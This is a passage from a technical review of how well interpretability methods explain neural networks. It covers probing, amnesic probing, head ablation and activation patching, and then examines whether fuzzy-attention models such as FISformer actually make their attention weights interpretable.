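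They tested this on parts of speech in ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gains 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging but can memorise almost any labels, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

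*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but its random tag never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for learning random tags. Its own probe scored 74.5% on them, although other tests had suggested that this probe learned little by itself.

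The single-head tests on BERT avoid this problem because they involve no training. But even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a property is present in the model, and the model may never use it.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's vectors and checking whether its predictions got worse:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the vectors in the last layer.
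2. Remove the directions that the classifier relied on. For one direction w of length 1, the new vector is h − (w · h)w, so removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).
3. Train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing anything from a vector can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The first three columns of numbers below come from their experiment, and the last two come from a later experiment with a more precise removal method. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

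| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal | After precise removal | After its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | – | – |

The last row shows why probing is not enough. A probe detects the start of a phrase far better than guessing would (59%), but BERT predicts words just as well without this information. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When they hid that word, prediction accuracy was 57.7%. Removing phrase-start information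 then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.25 for removing random directions.

The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. The method removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, and random removal did nearly as much harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. It then tested mean projection, which removes one direction for each label (41 for grammatical relations). This lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points, while the random control barely changed it. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than one would infer from the original drop to 7%. These methods remove only what a linear classifier can detect, so some of the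 property may remain in another form.

Current models also contain information that has little effect on a given behaviour. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found neurons that respond to the abstract structure of an everyday reasoning problem and others that respond to its specific content. Disturbing the content neurons had a larger effect than disturbing the structure neurons on how closely the model's answers matched people's.

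### Removing whole heads

Researchers can test a head directly by setting its output to zero (ablation), or remove many heads permanently (pruning). Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did both with an English–French translation model and with BERT. They removed the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder one at a time. Only eight removals significantly changed the model's baseline score of 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and four of those removals raised it. In BERT, they could reduce any one layer to its single best head and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

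When heads were pruned throughout the model, performance fell sharply once more than about 20% were gone from the translation model or 40% from BERT. Many heads that can be removed individually therefore can't all be removed together.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked which heads survive pruning. In their English–Russian translation models, some heads attended to the neighbouring word and others followed grammar. The best head for linking an object to its verb was right 84% of the time on film subtitles, against 46% for a fixed distance. They gave each encoder head a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

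$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h P(\text{gate } h \text{ is open})$$

Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. Heads with a clear positional or grammatical role were pruned last, which is good evidence that interpretable heads can be important. But the encoder kept training during pruning, so the remaining heads could have taken over functions of the removed ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which functions a small encoder needs than of which heads the original model relied on.

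The result of removing a head's output also depends on what replaces it. A zero vector may be unlike anything the head normally produces, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that substituting averages often barely distinguished between groups of heads in reasoning models. It used zeros instead, and describes the test as a measure of sensitivity, not the only correct measure of a head's effect.

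### How other heads can hide a head's role

A head may contribute to a model's output even if removing it has little effect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that similar heads can mask each other's importance because transformers rescale their vectors. Suppose two heads each add (1, 0) to the vector (0, 1), and the model then divides the total by its length. With both heads, (2, 1) becomes (0.89, 0.45). With one head, (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71), so removing one of the two heads lowers the first entry by only about a fifth. Removing both lowers it to 0.

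Removing a head can also change where later heads attend and what they pass on, because they compute their queries, keys and values from vectors that the removed head helped to build. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads that become active only when another head is missing. In such cases, ablation makes the model look more redundant than it is in normal use.

One kind of ablation keeps the attention pattern fixed. The researcher runs the model normally and stores the attention weights of every head, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero and the stored weights imposed on all the others. Later heads can't redirect their attention, so removing the head can affect the output only through the loss of the content it contributed. In ordinary ablation, removing the head can also change where later heads attend.

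The difference matters for induction heads. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms" again, an induction head attends from the second "Ms" to "Okafor" and copies the name. It can do this because an earlier head has added, at the position of "Okafor", the information that "Ms" came before it. Ordinary ablation of the earlier head removes that information, so the induction head no longer attends to "Okafor". With stored attention weights, the induction head still attends to "Okafor" and copies it, so ablating the earlier head should do little harm. If ordinary ablation did much more harm than ablation with stored weights, that would indicate that the earlier head mainly helps later heads attend to the right token.

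### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's computation with the same part from a run on a different input. Take two sentence openings that differ in one word: "The labels on the bottle", which should continue with "are", and "The label on the bottle", which should continue with "is". With invented probabilities, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the plural opening and store the output of every head. The probability of "are" is 0.90.
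2. Run it on the singular opening. The probability of "are" is 0.05.
3. Run the singular opening again, but replace one head's output at "bottle" with the stored one, and let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Measure the probability of "are" again. If it is now 0.56, the patch has closed 0.51 of a gap of 0.85, or 60%.
5. Repeat this for every other head.

The inserted vector is one the head actually produces, and the two openings differ only in number, so the test isolates how the model handles number.

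Researchers can also patch a head's attention weights and values separately. Suppose that at "bottle", the head gives 0.8 of its attention to "labels" in one run and to "label" in the other. The two heat maps look the same, and copying the weights from one run to the other changes nothing. Copying the value of "labels" into the "label" run moves the prediction towards "are". The heat map correctly shows which token the head reads, but not that the head carries information about whether the noun is singular or plural.

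Patching can reveal heads that ablation misses. If either of two heads is enough to produce "are", removing one has no effect, but patching one into the singular run changes the prediction. If the model needs both heads, patching in only one has no effect, but removing one hurts the prediction. It is therefore safer to use both methods.

### Number sequences in Llama 3.1-8B

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, combined attention with causal effects. They gave the model 29 numbers and asked it for the next one. The steps between numbers repeat, although no number does. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 and ends with 444, 450. The earlier +6 step was followed by −8, so after the final +6 the correct answer is 442.

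The model's average error over 10,000 sequences was 4.27. That is not much better than repeating the last number, which would be off by about 5, since the steps range from 1 to 9 in either direction. The interventions used 100 sequences that the model had continued exactly right, so the findings describe its successes.

Linear probes could decode the step −8 from the vector at 409 starting at about the seventh layer. To test whether the model uses this step, the researchers patched vectors into a run on a sequence containing only 100s. If the model retrieves −8 and adds it to the last number, the answer should be 92. They patched one position at a time and also copied the final token's query, so that this token would attend as in the original run. The probability of 92 rose sharply when they patched the position of 409 from layer 14 of 32 onwards.

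They then patched each head's output separately at the final token. For each head, they multiplied the resulting rise in the probability of 92, λ, by the head's value-weighted attention to each token t, and averaged over N sequences:

$$\text{importance}_t=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\,\alpha_{n,t}\,\lVert v_{n,t}\rVert$$

A head with a tidy attention map but no effect adds nothing to this score. The five highest-scoring tokens all have a plausible role: 450 and 444 give the last step, 417 marks the earlier +6, 409 marks the −8, and 436 is where the steps start to repeat.

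The score does not prove that a head's effect came through the tokens it attends to. If a head raises the probability by 0.2 and has value-weighted attention of 0.6 on token 436 and 0.3 on token 409, then 436 scores 0.12 and 409 scores 0.06, even if the whole effect came from 409. Of these five tokens, the evidence is strongest for 409, because patching its vector directly also changed the answer.

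In a last experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the keys of 417 and 409 but kept their values in place, which should send attention to the wrong step. The wrong answer, 456, became more probable and 442 less so, but 442 remained the more probable of the two. This shows that where the heads attend affects the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret the swap as a test of position against content, but a key also contains content, including information about what came before the token, so the swap does not separate the two cleanly.

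### When an attention map explains a step

These experiments support the view that an attention map can explain one step of a mechanism if interventions show that changing the head's output changes the behaviour, that the effect comes from the token the map highlights, and that moving the attention changes the result. For 409, Chowdhury and colleagues have good evidence on the first two points and partial evidence on the third. The map was useful for choosing where to intervene.

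A clear attention pattern is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention weights on repeated random tokens. To identify function-vector heads, they patched in each head's average output and measured whether it helped the model do a task when the examples in its prompt had shuffled answers. They then replaced the outputs of heads of each kind with their averages and gave the models new tasks with ten worked examples.

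Removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced it about as much as removing random heads, as long as the top 2% of function-vector heads were kept. The comparison favours function-vector heads somewhat, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on similar tasks. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

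The same attention pattern can therefore belong to a step that matters for one behaviour and hardly at all for another. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found a similar inconsistency when they removed heads one at a time and measured how well the models' predictions matched human reading times. In one small model, removing the heads with the strongest induction patterns improved the match most, but in small GPT-2 models the relationship was often reversed.

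## How fuzzy attention models compute their scores

In ordinary attention, each weight links two tokens, but in some fuzzy designs it links a token to one of its own features or to a learned rule. A rule can explain only what it scores, which the published equations specify.

### FISformer, step by step

Haznedar and Karacan built FISformer to forecast many variables at once, such as the electricity use of 321 clients. Each token is the recent history of one variable, represented by a vector of 256 or 512 entries, which they call features. FISformer computes queries, keys and values as usual but replaces the dot product with a small Takagi-Sugeno system. For token i and feature j, the steps are these:

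1. Pass the query entry q_ij through three Gaussian membership functions and the key entry k_ij through three others. It helps to think of each set as "low", "medium" and "high", though training can move them anywhere.
2. Form three rules. Rule r joins the r-th query function to the r-th key function, and its firing strength π is the product of the two degrees.
3. Compute each rule's output c, a linear formula in q_ij and k_ij.
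4. Average the outputs, weighted by the normalised firing strengths. The result is the score f_ij.
5. For each feature separately, apply the softmax across all the tokens to get the weights A_ij.
6. Multiply each weight by the matching entry of the same token's value.

In symbols, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\pi_{ijr}=\mu^q_r(q_{ij})\,\mu^k_r(k_{ij}),\qquad f_{ij}=\frac{\sum_r \pi_{ijr}\,c_{ijr}}{\sum_r \pi_{ijr}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{f_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{f_{mj}}},\qquad O_{ij}=A_{ij}\,v_{ij}$$

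In an invented example, a query entry is −1 and a key entry is 1. Both sets of membership functions have centres at −1, 0 and 1 and a width of 0.5.

| Rule | Degree for query | Degree for key | Firing strength | Normalised | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | k + 1 = 2 |
| Medium and medium | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.965 | k = 1 |
| High and high | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | q + k = 0 |

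The score is 0.018 × 2 + 0.965 × 1 + 0.018 × 0, or about 1. The query is low and the key is high, but the rule for two medium entries gets 96.5% of the weight. No rule fits this token well, but the normalised weights don't show this because they only measure how well each rule fits relative to the others.

The example also depends on FISformer having only three rules per feature. The standard fuzzy network in *SoftTri* (2026) would have a full set of nine rules here, including "query low and key high". FISformer can cover that combination only if training moves the centres of one pair to match it.

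### What FISformer's rules connect

In each rule, the query and key entries come from the same token, so the score depends on one token rather than a pair. The resulting map has a row for each token and a column for each feature. With 321 clients as tokens and 512 features, it has 164,352 entries, none of which describes a pair of clients.

Haznedar and Karacan describe the weights as mappings between tokens, and once call f_ij the score between the i-th query and the j-th key, but in their formulas j counts features. The computation they estimate also fits the reading that each score depends on only one token. It grows in proportion to the number of tokens because the mechanism "performs fuzzy reasoning independently along the token axis". Applying three rules to every pair of the 321 clients, for each of 512 features, would take about 158 million rule evaluations per layer, compared with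 about 493,000 under the published formulas.

In the last step, FISformer also multiplies each value by its own token's weight but, unlike ordinary attention, doesn't add the results across tokens, so no token's value reaches another token. Tokens affect one another only through the softmax denominator.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 1, 0 and 0 for some feature, and all their values are 1. The third token then changes, and its score rises to 2.

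| Token | Score before | Output before | Score after | Output after | Output after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.576 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.212 | 2 | 0.665 | 3.14 |

The outputs of tokens 1 and 2 shrink by the same factor. This holds for any scores and any nonzero values, because the denominator cancels when one output is divided by the other:

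$$\frac{O_{1j}}{O_{2j}}=e^{f_{1j}-f_{2j}}\cdot\frac{v_{1j}}{v_{2j}}$$

The third token does not appear in this ratio. In an ordinary attention head, temperature could affect the vector for electricity demand without affecting the vector for wind speed. This can't happen in a FISformer layer, so its weights can't show that temperature matters for demand in particular.

The denominator also discards most of what distinguishes the other tokens. For a given feature, one token with a score of 2 affects the rest as much as two tokens with scores of about 1.31, because e² is about twice e^1.31.

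The feed-forward network that follows is nonlinear and processes each token separately, so shrinking a feature by the same factor may change one variable's forecast more than another's. But other variables can affect a forecast only through these denominators. Each of the model's two to four layers has one denominator per feature, and it is the same for every token.

The layer may also have little effect at all. The weights for each feature add up to 1 across tokens, so on the Traffic dataset, which has 862 variables, the average weight is about 0.001. An attention head with small weights can still produce a sizeable output because it sums many terms, but FISformer keeps only one. With the usual residual connection, the token's old vector passes through unscaled, and the fuzzy layer adds a term that is tiny unless the values are very large or a later step rescales it. One could test how much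 the interaction matters by replacing every denominator with a constant and checking whether the forecasts change.

All of this follows from the published equations. Code that compared each query with other tokens' keys, or summed over values, would implement a different mechanism.

FISformer avoids two problems of ordinary attention, but only because it moves no content between tokens. If the values are nonzero, different weights can't give the same output, since each weight is the output divided by the value. Labels on a heat map are also more accurate, because each position keeps mostly its own token's content.

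The rules' conditions are also hard to read. "Low" describes an entry of a query. That entry is a learned mixture of everything in the token's vector, so it has no unit or name. *DCNFIS* (2023), which puts a fuzzy classifier on top of a convolutional network, acknowledges a similar limit. The trained classifier translates directly into rules, but those rules refer only to its inputs, which are the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer.

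### The Fuzzy Attention Layer

The model in *A Fuzzy Logic-based Approach to Predict Human Interaction by Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2024) compares tokens with rules instead of with other tokens. It predicts whether two people are holding hands while they look at pictures. Its data come from caps that use near-infrared light to estimate changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Depending on the version of the model, each token holds either the readings of all channels at one moment or the readings of one channel over time.

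Each rule r has a learned centre m_r, which serves as a prototype, and a learned width for every entry. The layer projects token i to a query q_i, measures how close the query is to each prototype, and averages the rules' outputs u_r:

$$w_{ir}=\text{softmax}_r\!\left(-\sum_d\frac{(q_{id}-m_{rd})^2}{2\sigma_{rd}^2}\right),\qquad o_i=\sum_r w_{ir}\,u_r$$

These are the normalised firing strengths of a Takagi-Sugeno system. Jiang and colleagues' final formula omits the minus sign and, as printed, would give the most weight to the rule that fits worst. Their derivation includes the sign, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

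The model uses ten rules, the number at which performance peaked, so the map has ten weights for each token, however long the sequence is. The paper describes a weight as the rule's focus on a token, but the softmax runs over the rules. Each token's ten weights therefore sum to 1, and a single rule can have a weight of 0.9 for every token.

Jiang and colleagues define a rule's output as either a single value or a linear function of the input. In both cases, the layer's output at a position depends only on the token at that position, so tokens do not interact in the layer. The feed-forward network also processes each position separately. When fuzzy layers replace all the attention layers, the model first combines information from different tokens when it averages the encoder's outputs over the sequence. It then joins the averages for the two people and passes them to a classifier.

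Jiang and colleagues say that the fuzzy layer helps the encoder capture interactions between channels. This is possible when each token is a moment in time, because a rule can respond to a combination of channels within that token. When each token is a channel, the fuzzy layer can't relate one channel to another, so any interaction between channels must arise in the classifier, after the averaging. In some of their experiments, they replaced only one or two of the three attention layers, so the remaining attention layers could still move content between tokens.

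Jiang and colleagues offer a way to read the prototypes in terms of the original signal. If the query is q = Wx + b and the matrix W is invertible, the input that matches a prototype exactly is

$$x=W^{-1}(m_r-b)$$

For other matrices, a pseudoinverse gives a least-squares solution. Recovering x turns a prototype into a pattern of brain activity that a neuroscientist can inspect. It doesn't do this for the rule's separate conditions, because each still concerns one entry of the query, which is a mixture of input entries. In later layers, the recovered x is the vector that the previous layer produced, not the signal.

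### Gaussian rules as dot-product attention

Jiang and colleagues expand the square in the firing strength and point out that one of the resulting terms resembles the dot product in self-attention. If all the rules have the same widths, the match is closer than a resemblance. Dropping the token index, and writing σ_d for the shared width of entry d, the exponent for rule r is:

$$-\sum_d\frac{(q_d-m_{rd})^2}{2\sigma_d^2}=-\sum_d\frac{q_d^2}{2\sigma_d^2}+\sum_d\frac{q_d\,m_{rd}}{\sigma_d^2}-\sum_d\frac{m_{rd}^2}{2\sigma_d^2}$$

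The first term on the right is the same for every rule. Adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged, so this term drops out:

$$w_r=\text{softmax}_r\big(q\cdot k_r+b_r\big),\qquad k_{rd}=\frac{m_{rd}}{\sigma_d^2},\qquad b_r=-\sum_d\frac{m_{rd}^2}{2\sigma_d^2}$$

This is dot-product attention over a fixed set of learned keys, one per rule, plus a bias that doesn't depend on the input. The widths replace the square root of d_k as the scaling factor. If the biases are all equal, they cancel too.

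The electricity example from the first section satisfies the condition, because both rules use a width of 5 for temperature and 20 for humidity. The "high and high" rule is centred at 30 °C and 80%, so its key is (30/25, 80/400) = (1.2, 0.2) and its bias is −26. For "low and low", the key is (0.6, 0.1) and the bias is −6.5. On a day with 25 °C and 60% humidity, the dot products are 42 and 21, so the scores are 42 − 26 = 16 and 21 − 6.5 = 14.5. Softmax turns these into 0.818 and 0.182, the same normalised firing strengths as before.

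If the widths differ between rules, the squared terms no longer cancel. The weights still equal dot-product attention if the query also includes the square of each entry:

$$w_r=\text{softmax}_r\!\left(\sum_d q_d\,\frac{m_{rd}}{\sigma_{rd}^2}-\sum_d q_d^2\,\frac{1}{2\sigma_{rd}^2}+b_r\right)$$

Here the bias uses each rule's own widths. A Gaussian fuzzy layer therefore computes its weights much as attention does. The main difference is that the fuzzy layer's keys are fixed after training, while ordinary attention computes new keys from every input.

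The algebra also weakens one argument for fuzzy attention. Jiang and colleagues plot both kinds of score for two-dimensional inputs. Dot-product scores form flat planes, but each fuzzy score has a peak, which they say offers insight into the pattern the model has learned. With equal widths, the softmax removes this difference, because the curvature comes from the squared term, which is the same for all the rules and cancels.

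The electricity example shows the effect. The table keeps humidity at 60% and raises the temperature.

| Temperature | Degree of "high temperature" | Firing strength of "high and high" | Normalised strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.818 |
| 30 °C | 1 | 0.607 | 0.989 |
| 40 °C | 0.135 | 0.082 | 1.000 |
| 50 °C | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 1.000 |

At 50 °C, the condition "high temperature" is almost entirely false according to its membership function, but the rule with that condition determines nearly the whole forecast. At this humidity, the rule gets more than half the weight at any temperature above 22.5 °C, whereas someone reading the membership function would expect it to apply only around 30 °C. When widths are unequal, the rule with the widest functions generally gets most of the weight for inputs far from all the centres, regardless of its label.

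Normalised strengths are even harder to interpret when rules have many conditions. For example, *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) applies 256 rules of 1,600 conditions each to scenes from the video game Doom. If all of a rule's conditions hold to degree 0.9, their product, the rule's firing strength, is about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁴. Normalising brings such numbers back to a usable scale but exaggerates small differences. A second rule whose conditions all hold to degree 0.89 would have a firing strength about 58 million times smaller. A person reading the normalised strengths would conclude that only the first rule applied, even though the conditions of both rules fit almost equally well.

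### Which problems carry over

Rule weights are a kind of attention weight, so some objections to attention apply to them directly. Rule weights must add up to 1 even when no rule fits, and Liang and colleagues identified this property as the cause of attention sinks. A rule with a small weight can also dominate the output if its output vector is long enough, just as a token can.

The proof of non-uniqueness may not apply here. Different weights on ten rules can give the same output only if the ten output vectors are dependent in the sense of the earlier proof, and they need not be if they have nine or more entries. But Jiang and colleagues report that their trained model contains similar rules. If two rules have nearly the same output, weight can move between them with little effect on the prediction, so it means little to say which one was decisive.

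As in FISformer, the fuzzy attention layer does not pass content between tokens. If every attention layer in an encoder is fuzzy, content from different tokens therefore does not mix, and the label on each position stays accurate.

### Other places for fuzzy logic

Some designers make only the inputs fuzzy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a language model by Huang and Raza that receives extra features for each token, such as cues about its part of speech or positive sentiment. Membership functions grade these features, and a gated adapter merges them into the model. The features have understandable names, but nothing guarantees that the model's predictions depend on them. Attention then combines the tokens, and its weights need the same tests as those in any other transformer.

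Oskin's own design puts fuzzy logic into the feed-forward network. Each unit computes either "A and B" as A × B or "A but not B" as A × (1 − B), where A and B are degrees between 0 and 1. These units work within a single token, but Oskin also adds fuzzy quantifiers that run along the text and let tokens interact. One of them keeps a running maximum that fades at a learned rate, to record whether a feature has occurred recently. It typically lost half its strength within about 1.5 tokens. An attention map would not show this route between tokens.

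Other designers modify the scores and keep the weight for every pair of tokens. Chakraborty and Heintz (2025), in *Enhancing Time Series Forecasting with Fuzzy Attention-Integrated Transformers*, call their method FANTF and say that it uses learnable fuzzy membership functions. Their formula for the scores contains none:

$$\text{Scores}=\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\delta\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

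FANTF's equations define standard attention with random noise scaled by a learned number δ, and its algorithm lists the same calculation. Haznedar and Karacan describe FANTF as applying a fuzzy membership mapping to the token embeddings, which doesn't match these equations. The equations contain no rules to read, and if δ is 0, they reduce to standard attention.

Chakraborty and Heintz argue that learnable fuzziness makes the model easier to interpret. But noise could make it harder to interpret if the model still adds it to the scores when forecasting. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The lower-scoring token would then get the larger weight about 8% of the time, so two runs on the same data could produce different heat maps.

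Fuzzy logic can also go into the values. In *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), Oskin leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged and passes each value through a sigmoid, a function that returns a number between 0 and 1. Each entry of a value is then the degree to which some feature holds at that token. The head averages these degrees using its attention weights:

$$o_{ic}=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_{jc},\qquad 0<v_{jc}<1$$

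In the first section's example, "not", "very" and "good" had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a feature for negation holds to degrees 1, 0.01 and 0.1 at these tokens, the head's output for that feature is 0.665 + 0.002 + 0.009 = 0.676, nearly all of it from "not". Each token's share of the output is well defined because every term is positive, so terms can't cancel within a feature. Ordinary values can be negative, which allows cancellation. Even with fuzzy values, terms can still cancel when the heads are combined, because Oskin doesn't constrain the matrix that combines them.

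Oskin adds two penalties during training because a sigmoid alone does not make a feature meaningful. The first pushes all degrees towards 0, so that a feature is usually off, and the second pushes each degree towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. People still have to name the features by looking at the tokens that activate them most.

In the last type, fuzzy rules decide how much each head counts. Adame, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *Adaptive Attention Reasoning Transformer Using Neuro-Fuzzy Modulation*, work with tables of measurements, such as an engine's fuel rate and speed. Each measurement becomes a token. A clustering algorithm first groups the data, and every cluster supplies the centres and widths for one rule. The model has as many rules as heads, and in each layer it multiplies the output of head k by the normalised firing strength φ_k:

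$$\text{head}_k' = \varphi_k(x)\cdot\text{head}_k$$

If a rule's strength is close to 0, its head has almost no effect for that input. The rules' conditions are about the measurements, so they are easier to read than conditions on queries and keys. But the rules explain only which heads the model uses for which kind of input. How a head processes the tokens still depends on ordinary attention.

Training also makes the rules look neater than the model's task alone would. Adame and colleagues found that with ten or more rules, the training signal reaching the fuzzy system was very weak, so they added a second objective that bypasses the transformer. It rewards similar firing strengths for examples with similar correct answers, and different strengths for examples with different answers. Rules that separate the classes cleanly may therefore reflect this added objective rather than how the heads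 divide the work.

With a single rule, the normalised strength is 1 for every input, so the fuzzy system has no effect. Adame and colleagues compared their model with others on four regression datasets. On two of these, engine behaviour and concrete strength, the scores they report for their model are identical to those of its one-rule version, so the fuzzy rules contributed nothing to the predictions in these two comparisons.

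## What has been shown about the interpretability of fuzzy models

A membership degree always lies between 0 and 1, whereas an entry of an ordinary hidden vector has no natural scale because the next layer can multiply it by any number. Supporters of fuzzy models also point out that the rules have a fixed if-then form. Júnior, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Deep Fuzzy Systems in regression applications*, call fuzzy systems "inherently interpretable" and describe their rules as imitating human thought.

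Oskin also argues that a rule the model computes with avoids three problems of tools that explain a model after training. Such a tool can be wrong about the model, its results depend on disputed settings, and people have to rebuild it whenever the model changes.

This argument is sound for the form of a rule. If a unit computes A × (1 − B), then "A but not B" describes its arithmetic correctly, whatever A and B represent. But people usually choose the names of A and B after training, so the names need the same kind of evidence as any other explanation.

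### What makes a rule readable

Specialists in fuzzy systems have their own criteria for readability. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, divide them into structural criteria, such as the number of rules and conditions, and semantic criteria, which concern the meaning of the fuzzy sets. One common semantic criterion is that neighbouring sets should differ enough to deserve different names. For two sets with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and widths σ₁ and σ₂, on inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, they measure this difference as:

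$$D=\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$$

Sets with centres at 0.50 and 0.60 and widths of 0.20 and 0.25 have a D of 0.11. Calling one "medium" and the other "high" would be misleading, because almost any input belongs to both to a similar degree. Researchers usually ask for a D above about 0.4.

Khaled and colleagues trained five-rule Takagi-Sugeno systems on nine datasets. When they trained only for accuracy, the average D between neighbouring sets ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. They then alternated steps that reduce the error with steps that move the centres towards a target D. The table shows results for five of the nine datasets. R² is the share of the variation that the model predicts.

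| Dataset | R², accuracy only | D, accuracy only | R², alternating | D, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Daily bicycle hire | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Power plant output | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Accuracy changed little except on the airfoil noise data, so making the fuzzy sets more distinct need not reduce accuracy much. But even a system with five rules and named inputs had to be trained specifically to be readable.

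A low D is more informative than a high one. Two sets with the same centre and widths of 0.1 and 0.6 have a D of 0.5, but the labels "low" and "high" would not fit them. With five centres between 0 and 1, neighbouring centres can be at most 0.25 apart on average, so an average D of 0.5 requires neighbouring sets to differ in width as well. Khaled and colleagues also found that 50 rules were too many to keep the sets distinct without leaving gaps or losing coherent meanings.

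Interpretability also depends on how many rules fire at once. A Gaussian membership function never reaches exactly zero, so in principle every rule contributes to every output. It is more useful to count the fewest rules needed to make up, say, 90% of the total firing strength.

### FISformer's forecasts and its rules

Haznedar and Karacan state that FISformer improves accuracy, robustness to noise and interpretability, but their experiments measure only forecasting error. They mainly compared it with iTransformer, which also treats each variable as a token but uses ordinary attention. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), averaged over several forecast lengths. The last column shows the results of an experiment in which they replaced standard self-attention with the fuzzy mechanism.

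| Dataset | FISformer | iTransformer | Reported gain from the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (ECL) | 0.172 | 0.178 | 3.7% |
| Transformer temperature (ETT) | 0.375 | 0.383 | 2.2% |
| Exchange rates | 0.356 | 0.360 | 1.2% |
| Road occupancy (Traffic) | 0.417 | 0.428 | 2.7% |
| Weather | 0.256 | 0.258 | 0.9% |
| Solar power | 0.232 | 0.233 | 0.6% |
| Road traffic (PEMS) | 0.122 | 0.119 | −2.3% |

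The gains in the last column nearly match the differences between the first two, so the swap is probably the same comparison again rather than separate evidence. On ECL, for example, the error falls from 0.178 to 0.172, or 3.4%. Haznedar and Karacan give one error for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so a difference of 0.001 could be chance. The loss on PEMS comes from one of its four subsets, where FISformer's error was 0.138 and iTransformer's was 0.113.

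Adding the fuzzy mechanism to Informer, an older and weaker forecaster whose tokens are time steps, lowered the MSE by 18.1% on average. The mechanism can therefore help more when the original model is weak.

According to its published equations, FISformer moves no content between tokens. If the code follows these equations, a model with very little interaction between variables forecasts about as well as one with full attention. Forecasting on these datasets may therefore require little interaction, which would make them poorly suited to testing explanations of that interaction. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped their news datasets for a similar reason.

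Haznedar and Karacan don't test interpretability or robustness to noise, and they don't show any learned rules. The number of rules alone would make them hard to read, because each token has its own membership functions for each feature. They don't state which width they chose for ECL, but with its 321 clients and a width of 512, one layer would have 321 × 512 × 3 = 493,056 rules. A width of 256 would halve the count.

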